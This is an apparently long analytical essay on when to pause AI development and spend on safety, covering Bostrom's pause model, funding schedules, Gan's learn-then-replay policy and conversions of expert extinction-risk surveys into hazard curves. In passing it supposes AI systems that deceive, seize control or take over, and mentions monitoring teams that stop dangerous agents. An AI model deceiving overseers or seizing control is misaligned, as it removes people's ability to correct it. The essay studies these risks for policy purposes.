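Bostrom agrees that there would be much less reason to hurry if medicine could defeat ageing without superintelligence. For example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for safer AI, because their risk of death over that time would be no higher than it is over ten years now.

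He also calculates what would happen if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI was ready. With AGI ready now and a launch risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a launch risk of 80 percent, it grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 if people discount the future at 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. In this scenario, a successful launch doesn't lengthen anyone's life. People still launch eventually because safety keeps improving and they are impatient for the better life that he assumes will follow.

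A commenter complained that Bostrom works out the consequences of such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is, although he varies the rate of safety progress in great detail. The simple model's results depend heavily on that likelihood. A 25 percent chance of reaching a life expectancy of 1,400 years through ordinary medicine raises life expectancy without superintelligence from 40 years to 380. The risk of catastrophe below which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97 percent to 73 percent, and at even odds of a breakthrough it drops to 49 percent.

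Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that longevity research has been slow and that expensive treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, and sees this as another reason to pause late if people pause at all. Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone signs up.

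### A rate nobody has measured

All these waits depend on how fast safety research reduces the launch risk, and nobody has measured that. Bostrom offers a range of rates and asks readers not to fixate on the numbers, but the best wait varies widely across that range. In the basic model, with a launch risk of 50 percent, it is best to launch immediately if progress is 1 percent a year and to wait more than nine years if it is 10 percent.

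Test results can't easily show how fast launch risk is falling. The Mythos models' sandbox results improved thirteenfold, but those tests don't measure the chance that a superintelligent system would seize control. Treating that improvement as a fall in launch risk would put safety progress near the bottom of Bostrom's table, where a year or two of waiting is enough. The risk could even rise during a wait if developers use the time to make the system more capable.

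Underestimating the rate of progress can reduce life expectancy more than overestimating it. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent and people launch at once because they expect progress of 1 percent a year. Their life expectancy is 700 years. If progress would have been 10 percent a year, waiting 9.4 years would have given them 910, so they lose 210 years. Now suppose they wait 9.4 years in the hope of 10 percent progress and get only 1 percent. Their life expectancy is 612 years, 88 fewer than if they had launched immediately. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should therefore wait, even if they count only people alive today and use Bostrom's high death rate.

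## When to spend on safety work

Waiting makes a launch safer only if people use the time for safety work, which somebody has to fund. A government or foundation with no say over the launch date still has to choose between spending its money now and saving it for a more dangerous time. The better choice depends on the shape of the hazard curve and on how long the protection from that spending lasts.

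Durable protection lowers the hazard in every later period. If researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, and the method still works on later systems, developers can keep using it at little extra cost. Temporary protection lowers the hazard only while someone pays for it, as with a team that monitors AI agents and stops the dangerous ones. Much real work falls in between, and Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* lets the persistence of a risk reduction vary.

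R is again the cumulative hazard still ahead. Durable work that removes a fraction f of all later hazard reduces the total by f × R, while temporary work that removes the same fraction for one year reduces it by f times that year's hazard. Temporary work is therefore worth most when the hazard is highest, whereas durable work is worth most as early as possible, when R is largest, provided people can already do it well.

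The table applies this to the four illustrative curves that each give a 25 percent chance of catastrophe over 20 years. Each entry is the reduction in cumulative hazard, out of a total of 0.288.

| Protection | Constant | Rising | Peaked | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut all later hazard by 5%, from year 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| The same, from year 5 | 0.0108 | 0.0134 | 0.0134 | 0.0067 |
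| The same, from year 10 | 0.0072 | 0.0115 | 0.0019 | 0.0029 |
| Halve the hazard for one year, from year 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0014 | 0.0019 | 0.0199 |
| The same, from year 5 | 0.0072 | 0.0029 | 0.0230 | 0.0099 |
| The same, from year 10 | 0.0072 | 0.0057 | 0.0019 | 0.0050 |
| The same, from year 19 | 0.0072 | 0.0199 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 |

On the peaked curve, a year of monitoring is twelve times as valuable during the peak as at any other time, so it makes sense to save the monitoring budget until then. On the declining curve, the same budget should go into the first year. Durable work never gains from a later start in this table, but on the rising and peaked curves a five-year delay reduces its value by only about 7 percent, because so little of the hazard falls in those five years.

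Delay can pay if the work improves. Postponing durable work by a year loses f times that year's hazard, h. If an extra year of knowledge would raise f by a proportion g, waiting gains about g × f × R. For a small amount of work, waiting is therefore better when

g > h/R

In year 0, h/R is 5 percent a year on the constant curve, about 1 percent on the rising and peaked curves, and 15 percent on the declining curve. On the peaked curve, it jumps to 17 percent when the peak begins in year 5. Someone who expects a peak has good reason to let research methods mature before it begins, but very little reason to keep waiting after that.

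### What improves with waiting

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives a reason to expect later work to be better: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was larger, that policy work would have done more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

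He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He expected most AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold improvement over 25 years is almost 10 percent a year. That is enough to justify waiting if the hazard curve is constant or rising, or if it is peaked and the peak is still ahead, but not if it is declining.

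Some kinds of work are still better done early. Correcting a field that is heading in the wrong direction helps more the sooner it happens. Training people and making organisations more efficient also bring benefits for longer if done early. Increasing the money and people available for later work can matter even more. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work. But he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse, and that growth slows once the people most likely to join have joined.

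Some research also needs an early start because its steps have to happen in sequence, just as builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. Hiring more people can't make up for missing years. Ord was least sure about this consideration, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

In 2014 he recommended spending the years to 2024 mostly on choosing directions, building skills and growing the field, with more research on specific risks after that. He made exceptions for early research that showed whether a risk was real or gave the field academic credibility. His dates came from a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, the median was 2050. Safety researchers can now experiment on capable AI agents, so nearsightedness is a weaker objection to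 direct work than it was.

### Preparing for an early date

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when AI will arrive favours more direct work now. Many people will have had time to work on safety if it arrives late, but if it arrives early, only the people already working can help, and each accounts for a larger share of the total effort.

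Research has diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, Cotton-Barratt expects each doubling of effort to add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher-year therefore raises that chance about ten times as much after 100 researcher-years of work as after 1,000.

He compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. In his first model, the relative value of the early-AI work is the product of three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how well people can already see what would help in each case, and how much more total work the late-AI problem will receive. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians gave

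0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on early AI was therefore about three times as valuable, although the researchers thought early AI only about a fifth as likely.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work. Adding 1 percent to all past work on a problem keeps the total 1 percent higher from then on, so the head start from working on late AI never disappears. Only two ratios matter: the likelihood of early AI relative to late AI, which is 0.22, and the amount of past work on late AI relative to early AI, which has a median of 3. Their product, 0.66, is the value of early-AI work relative to late-AI work, so late-AI work is about one and a half times as valuable.

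Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and he didn't trust the inputs much. Estimates of how much more work the late-AI problem would receive ran from 1.4 times to 30 times, and that range alone moves the first model's answer from 0.5 to 10. The likelihoods also date from 2015. Someone who now thinks early and late AI equally likely would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so preparing for early AI would be the better choice under both.

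He suspected that people neglect early dates partly because they hate looking silly. A researcher who prepares for an event with a 1 percent chance will almost always seem, in hindsight, to have wasted the time.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates how likely each arrival date for AI is from how much difference safety work would make if that date were right. It disputes the view that the work would obviously make more difference if AI arrived early. Ord told the interviewer Wiblin that work aimed at early AI is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wants a balanced portfolio. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for planning across many dates because nobody has enough evidence to pin one down.

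### How fast a foundation should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) turns these considerations into a spending schedule. It models one funder who controls all the philanthropic money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, such as safety methods and trained staff, or influence over AI developers. Unspent money earns a return.

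Spending a lot at once is inefficient in the model, because doubling a year's spending speeds up the growth of research by only 23 percent and the growth of influence by only 15 percent. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so the first and last gains in preparedness help little and those in the middle help a great deal.

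If Q(t) is the chance of success when AGI arrives at time t, p(t) the probability density of that arrival date, and d a discount rate for other catastrophes, the funder maximises

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

In effect, this is a launch risk of 1 − Q at an unknown date. Saving money lets the funder buy more later, but AGI might arrive first.

The next table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

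| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending is at most 3 percent a year. With AGI expected around 2040 and medium difficulty, the best spending schedule raised the discounted chance of success by about 15 percent compared with spending 4 percent a year. The improvement was under 2 percent when the problem was hard and the median AGI date was 2050.

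A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off. This is because a funder with little time has to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve quickly, while one with more time can let the money grow until it is enough to get there.

Research also lasts longer than influence. Cook and Corlouer guess that research loses about 3 percent of its value a year and influence about 25 percent, which gives half-lives of 23 years and a little under three. Influence is therefore much closer to temporary protection. Suppose the hazard follows the peaked curve, and some work cuts it by 5 percent at first but then loses its effect. If the effect fades as fast as influence, starting in year 5 removes 2.7 times as much hazard as starting in year 0. If it fades as slowly as research, the later start removes only 7 percent more. A funder who expected that peak could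 buy research early and save more of the influence budget for later, although Cook and Corlouer also expect competition to eventually raise the price of influence to 50 times its 2015 level.

Saving for a peak in the hazard works only if the funder sees the peak coming. Cook and Corlouer test this with a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is a known, short time away. A six-month warning, in which the funder spends a tenth of the remaining money, raises the discounted chance of success by 36 percent. A one-year warning, in which the funder spends a fifth, raises it by 56 percent. To their surprise, the possibility of an alarm also made it better to spend faster before the alarm.

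The schedule is now mostly out of date. It was published in October 2022, when the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2040. More than half of the wealth in the underlying estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success from 32 percent to 22 percent, and a poorer funder should also spend a smaller share each year.

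The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits spending as little as five minutes on some of them. It also leaves out most research the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. A funder today would need to ask what AI companies and governments will do anyway. The case for spending more than 3 percent a year held across most of their inputs, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

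### A budget for a whole country

Jones asks how much the United States should spend on safety work if AI poses a one-time risk of killing everyone some years from now. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

In his main example, the risk is 1 percent and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and one full year of GDP would remove half of that half. If X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

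0.5% × (1 + 2^(−X))

The first dollars therefore do the most good. Jones finds that the best budget for people alive today is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the whole decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the country also cares about one future generation of the same size, the best budget rises to 29.5 percent.

The date of the danger affects the yearly budget and the total in opposite ways.

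| Years until the danger | Yearly spending | Total, in years of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.85 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 1.58 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 2.04 | 0.62% |

A country with less time should spend more each year, but it still buys less protection in total.

These budgets depend on the size of the risk and how effectively spending reduces it. If the original risk were only 0.1 percent, or if spending could remove only a tenth of the original risk, the best budget would be zero. When Jones ran ten million simulations with different inputs, the best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent in about two thirds. As he told Gilson (2026), "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

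The calculation supports a large budget more strongly than it supports any particular schedule. In Jones's formula only total spending matters, so a dollar spent in the last year before the danger buys as much safety as a dollar spent today. Yet a small research field could hardly absorb 15.8 percent of GDP in its first year. Under the diminishing returns that Cook and Corlouer assume, a sudden increase would buy much less safety than the same money spread over the decade. This is a reason to start early even if the danger is 20 years away.

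### Learning first

At AI companies, safety research competes with customers and capability research for computing power. Gan asks how to order these uses during the 18-month takeoff if a government wants to promise two things. The first is that the hazard across three companies never exceeds 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month. The second is that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

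The ceiling on the hazard determines the minimum researchers must learn about safety. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers therefore need to learn enough to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.

Even a company that puts all its computing power into safety can't rush this. In Gan's scenario, half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows only with the square root of the power used. Going from 5 percent of computing power to 100 percent multiplies learning by

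0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74

At that speed, one halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. The two promises allow 30 months in total, 18 for the normal takeoff and 12 for delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough, and no policy can meet both promises.

He then gives a policy he calls learn-then-replay, which comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, companies stop advancing capabilities and put everything into safety research. Then they repeat the development path they would have followed at full speed, exactly a year late. Because of the compute overhang, that path takes only an eighth of their computing power, which leaves seven eighths for safety.

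Both promises hold under this policy if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. This threshold is above the theoretical minimum mainly because training new systems adds step hazard, which doubles the hazard at the end and requires one more halving. The risk of catastrophe over the takeoff is 8 percent at the threshold and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario.

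With the ceiling alone, the chance of catastrophe could be as high as 77 percent, which would happen if the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

Customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but at 100 percent over the first two. The five-year loss is smaller because computing power and service quality grow so quickly that most of the value comes after the takeoff. If the takeoff normally lasted 36 months, the five-year loss would be 43 percent. If a government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, companies could learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving customers during the replay. The loss would then be 4.1 percent over five years and about half over the first two, and the remaining risk would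 be 8 percent.

These results depend on early knowledge carrying over to stronger systems. If half of it becomes useless by the end of the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs research to be 7 percent more productive than Gan assumes, so it can no longer keep both promises in his main scenario. The theoretical minimum productivity in that case is only 49 percent of what he assumes, so a policy that does more of its learning later might still succeed.

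The window for later learning is narrow. Gan adds a looser hazard ceiling of 0.15 a month to his comparison of 12-month pauses, in the case where half of early knowledge fades and research productivity triples. After the pause, companies return to using their usual 5 percent of computing power for safety. Only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet both the ceiling and the learning requirement. If a pause begins earlier, researchers learn too little that will still apply to the final systems, and if it begins later, the hazard already exceeds the ceiling.

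## Reading published risk estimates as hazard curves

Anyone deciding when to pause AI development or spend a safety budget needs to know the shape of the hazard curve, but most people who publish risk estimates give a single probability. If they also state the event and an end date, that probability determines only the area under the curve up to that date.

Many public statements specify even less about the hazard curve. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, the DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 percent or more. Without a date, a 10 percent risk could mean about 1 percent a year for a decade or 0.1 percent a year for a century. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees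 "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", which describes the curve's shape but gives no number for its height.

### Who estimated what, and by when

The much-quoted median of 25 percent by 2100 comes from the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and conducted the ninth wave in May and June 2026. The institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which Hadshar describes, brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about the near future.

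*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another wave of the survey in 2024. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes an individual estimate of more than 10 percent "within the next decade" from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science.

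| Respondents and date | Event | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, middle half 14–50% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% |
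| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | An outcome such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each risk | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as extinction | Long run, in the main question | 38–51% of them gave at least 10% |
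| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% |

The AI safety leaders' 25 percent covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause, not only AI. One respondent attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The organisers also invited people who already worked on existential risk, which probably raises the median.

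*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result can't be converted into a hazard rate, because someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent.

### One figure, two curves

A 25 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.288. If the hazard were constant over the about 74 years from February 2026 to the end of 2099, it would be 0.39 percent a year.

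Now suppose 80 percent of the hazard falls in the ten years around AGI. The AI safety leaders' median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, so we can use 2028 to 2037 as that decade. Its cumulative hazard is 0.230, or 2.3 percent a year, and the remaining 0.058 is spread over the other 64 years at 0.09 percent a year. The 80 percent figure is illustrative, because nobody asked the respondents when they expected the danger.

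| | Constant | Peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before 2028 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Chance within ten years of the survey | 3.8% | 17% |
| Chance from 2038 to 2100, for a world that reaches 2038 | 21% | 5% |
| Share of the total hazard that falls after 2037 | 84% | 19% |

A training programme that produces its first researchers in 2038 would still be worth funding under the constant curve, but would mostly be too late under the peaked one. A funder who believes the peaked curve should have durable protection ready by 2028 and reserve most of the monitoring budget for the following decade. Delaying AGI gives researchers time to lower a peak caused by AGI, but doesn't reduce a constant hazard unrelated to AGI.

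The peak's date is much less certain than the table suggests. The AI safety leaders defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer work alone. AI might become able to seize control before it can do the physical jobs.

AI researchers' dates vary even more with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues found a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. If the hazard peaked at the second milestone, most of the peak could fall after 2100, outside the period the 25 percent estimate covers.

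Uncertainty about the date also flattens the curve that a forecaster reports. Suppose someone is sure that AI will bring a two-year acute period with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, but thinks it equally likely to begin at any time in the next twenty years. They would estimate the risk in nearly every one of those years at a little over 1 percent, which looks like a constant hazard even though they expect a hazard of 14 percent a year once the acute period begins. They should want monitoring that starts when AI reaches some level of capability, whatever the year.

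### Forecasts with several dates

Forecasts of the same event by 2030, 2050 and 2100 give some information about the shape of the hazard curve. The cumulative hazard H between two dates is the log of the ratio of the survival probabilities. Assuming rapid progress, the LEAP experts put the risk at 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, so H over those fifty years is ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054, and the hazard is about 0.11 percent a year. The table repeats this calculation for each period, with the first starting on the date of the forecast and each ending at the end of the year named.

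| Forecast | Yearly hazard to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, over 10% of people die, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| LEAP experts, the same, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| AI experts in 2022, over 10% of people die | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| AI experts in 2022, extinction | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, over 10% of people die | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
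| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |

Four of the six curves rise to a low, broad peak between 2031 and 2050. With rapid progress, the LEAP experts' hazard is already at its highest level and halves after 2050. The superforecasters' curve for extinction keeps rising, but their curve for mass death falls slightly, so a peak for one event is poor evidence of a peak for another. Each curve is drawn through the median estimates for each date, so it may not match any one person's beliefs.

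The 2022 participants disagreed more clearly about the risk after 2100. In a follow-up survey, they estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1 percent and 3 percent, while AI experts gave 6 percent and 7 percent. The superforecasters put about two thirds of the cumulative hazard to 2200 after 2100, compared with about 15 percent for the experts. The experts' answers fit an acute period of danger that mostly passes if people survive it, while the superforecasters' fit a danger that continues long after AGI arrives. Only 23 experts answered, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

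A forecast can also look front-loaded when the hazard is flat. LEAP's median expert gives a 62 percent chance of the smaller harm event by 2050 and, if it happens, an even chance that it happens by 2035. If both answers cover the same period, 31 percent of the probability falls in the first nine and a half years and another 31 percent in the following fifteen. But only 69 percent of worlds reach 2036 without such an event, so the hazard is 3.9 percent a year in the first stretch and 4.0 percent in the second.

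### Misread numbers

Hubinger gave a greater than 10 percent chance "within the next decade", and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten years in its headline. Shendruk quotes him correctly but restates the claim as a greater than 10 percent chance by 2030. If the hazard is constant over the decade and the total is exactly 10 percent, the chance by the end of 2030 is 4.4 percent, so the restatement more than doubles it. If Hubinger expects most of the danger in the 2030s, the error is larger.

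Comparing Hubinger's 10 percent directly with the AI safety leaders' 25 percent can mislead, because the estimates cover different horizons. On the constant curve, the leaders' 25 percent implies only 3.8 percent over ten years, which makes Hubinger more pessimistic than they are. On the peaked curve, it implies 17 percent, and he may be more optimistic. The events also differ, because he was talking about extinction alone.

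Two different risk estimates can imply the same annual hazard if they cover different periods. Hadshar lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 5 percent by 2070 beside Ord's estimate of 10 percent for AI. Ord's figure runs to 2120, though people often quote it as a figure for this century. If the hazard is constant, both estimates come to about 0.105 percent a year.

The choice of event can affect a risk estimate as much as the choice of date. In the discussion of the AI safety leaders' survey, one commenter put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with a colleague that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 9 percent chance of a takeover within ten years that ends in extinction, though the colleague's figure allows up to 300 years for the extinction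 to follow. Readers who saw the 35 and 9 percent figures without the events they describe could mistake them for two different views of AI.

If Hubinger's 10 percent a decade continued until 2100, the total risk would be 54 percent, not the 74 percent you get by adding the probabilities. Adding also overstates the combined risk from separate dangers. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would give an 85 percent chance of at least one, not 180 percent. By comparison, LEAP's experts imply only about a 16 percent chance of an event costing $100 billion or killing 50 people by 2031. The 272 experts' categories surely overlap, since a cyberattack can also be a dangerous capability and a product of competition. Those experts may also have counted losses that build up gradually rather than in a single event.

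Scaling a long-term figure down to a shorter period implicitly assumes a flat hazard. The 2022 experts gave a 3 percent risk of extinction from AI by 2100. A proportional share for the years to 2030 would be 0.31 percent, about 16 times the 0.02 percent the experts actually gave. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives about 400 times their actual forecast.

### If AGI arrives

Many estimates apply only if advanced AI exists. Grace and colleagues asked mainly about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better than people. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines presented the answers as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The unconditional risk from such machines is the conditional risk multiplied by the chance that they arrive. If they have an even chance of arriving by 2047, a 5 percent conditional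 risk gives a 2.5 percent risk from machines that arrive by then, though the catastrophe itself could come later.

In the 2022 follow-up survey, assuming AGI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the conditional question covered extinction from any cause. Still, two people who agree completely could give 2 percent and 6 percent if the first allowed for a two in three chance that AGI wouldn't arrive in time and the second assumed it would.

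The LEAP figures are also conditional, in this case on how fast AI progresses. A reader who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent. By 2030 that reader will know much more about the speed of progress, and should then move towards 2 percent if it is slow or 10 percent if it is rapid. A plan that can change in 2030 is therefore worth more than it would seem from the 6 percent average alone.

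Shendruk makes a more basic objection. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that a method is no help without data to put into it. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Both points are fair. Converting a guess into a yearly hazard adds no evidence, but it can expose an inconsistency. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25 percent by 2100, and thinks nearly all of it falls within ten years of an AGI they expect in 2033, can't consistently say the risk in the next decade is 4 percent.

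### Adding dates to a model

Carlsmith reached his 5 percent by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. Hadshar gives the first four: 65 percent that people can affordably build AI able to plan and seek power by 2070, 80 percent that they have strong incentives to do so, 40 percent that it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power, and 65 percent that some deployed systems do seek it and cause over a trillion dollars in damage. The product is about 14 percent, and the last two steps reduce it to 5 percent. The only date given for the steps is the 2070 deadline.

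An Effective Altruism Forum essay on structural uncertainty (doubt about how a model's parts fit together) compares this to a hurdler running alone, who either clears every hurdle or drops out. But in reality several outcomes are possible, and whichever happens first prevents the others. If researchers solve alignment in 2050, they prevent an AI takeover that would have happened in 2055. A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation before then would also prevent it.

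The essay keeps Carlsmith's steps but takes their probabilities from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Without dates, the risk of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control is 9.8 percent. The essay then draws dates at random from the survey answers, leaves the probabilities of the steps unchanged, and simulates the race thousands of times. This change in structure alone lowers the risk by about a third, to 6.7 percent.

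A model that used only median dates would miss this effect. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in such a model the solution would always come too late. But about 20 percent of respondents expected the solution before the catastrophe. Some of the reduction is less encouraging, because in some runs nuclear war or a lasting totalitarian government comes before the AI catastrophe.

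The mathematics is easiest with constant hazards. Let catastrophe have a hazard a and a solution to alignment have a rate b, and suppose a solution ends the danger for good. The chance that catastrophe comes first is

a/(a + b)

With a at 1 percent a year and b at 2 percent, this is one third. The race also produces a declining hazard curve, even though both rates are constant. After fifty years without a catastrophe, researchers have solved alignment in about 70 percent of the surviving worlds, so the average hazard has fallen from 1 percent a year to 0.3 percent.

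The essay's exact figures deserve little weight because its author disclaims expertise in AI risk, admits that some survey questions were ambiguous, and treats alignment as a problem that researchers solve all at once. In the essay's model, delaying the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk of losing control of it.

### Changing the date of AGI

McAleese's 2022 report on AI timelines, the source of the argument for facing AI before synthetic biology, treats AI's arrival date as a choice. He guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would carry a 50 percent risk at launch, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that risk by one percentage point. Each year of waiting would add about 0.003 percentage points of risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and other state risks. By these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300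 times as much risk as it adds.

McAleese used Ord's estimates to put the combined risk from new technologies such as engineered diseases at about 8 percent for the century. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.09 percent a year. This narrows the gap, but it is still about a tenth of the risk that a year of research removes.

A reviewer doubted the straight line, saying he would be very surprised if going from 50 percent to 49 took about as long as going from 2 percent to 1, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese replied that he had expected more researchers and more relevant experiments to cancel out the diminishing returns, but might have underestimated how much returns diminish.

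The table shows how much the objection matters. In the second column, research removes one percentage point a year until the launch risk reaches zero in 2072. In the third, it removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, which is also one point in the first year. Both columns include a background risk of 0.09 percent a year from 2022 until the launch. They include none after a successful launch, which is McAleese's assumption and one the reviewer also questioned.

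| Superintelligent AI arrives | Total risk, straight-line progress | Total risk, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 40% | 41% |
| 2050 | 24% | 30% |
| 2072 | 4% | 22% |
| 2145 | 10% | 14% |

With straight-line progress, the best launch date is 2072, and launching later only adds background risk. With diminishing returns, waiting lowers total risk until about 2145, but never below 14 percent. For an arrival in 2033, total risk differs by about one percentage point between the two assumptions, so the dispute matters mostly to people who would wait for decades.

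## Choosing a policy when the shape is unknown

Someone who isn't sure which hazard curve is right can give each one a probability and take the average. The average is useful for forecasting, but it can have a shape that none of the original curves has.

If the hazard is constant but unknown, the estimate of it falls with every safe year. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent a year, so the estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of the two, starts at about 5 percent. The chance of lasting ten years without a catastrophe is 37 percent at the higher hazard and 99 percent at the lower one. Ten safe years therefore reduce the probability of the higher hazard from 50 percent to 27 percent, and the estimate to 2.8 percent. After fifty safe years, the estimate is 0.17 percent.

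### Frailty

Medical statisticians use the term "frailty" for this hidden variation in risk. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes an imaginary trial in which an undiscovered gene gives half the untreated patients a hazard of 0.5 and the other half a hazard of 0.1. Researchers can see only the combined survival curve, whose hazard starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 as the frailer patients die.

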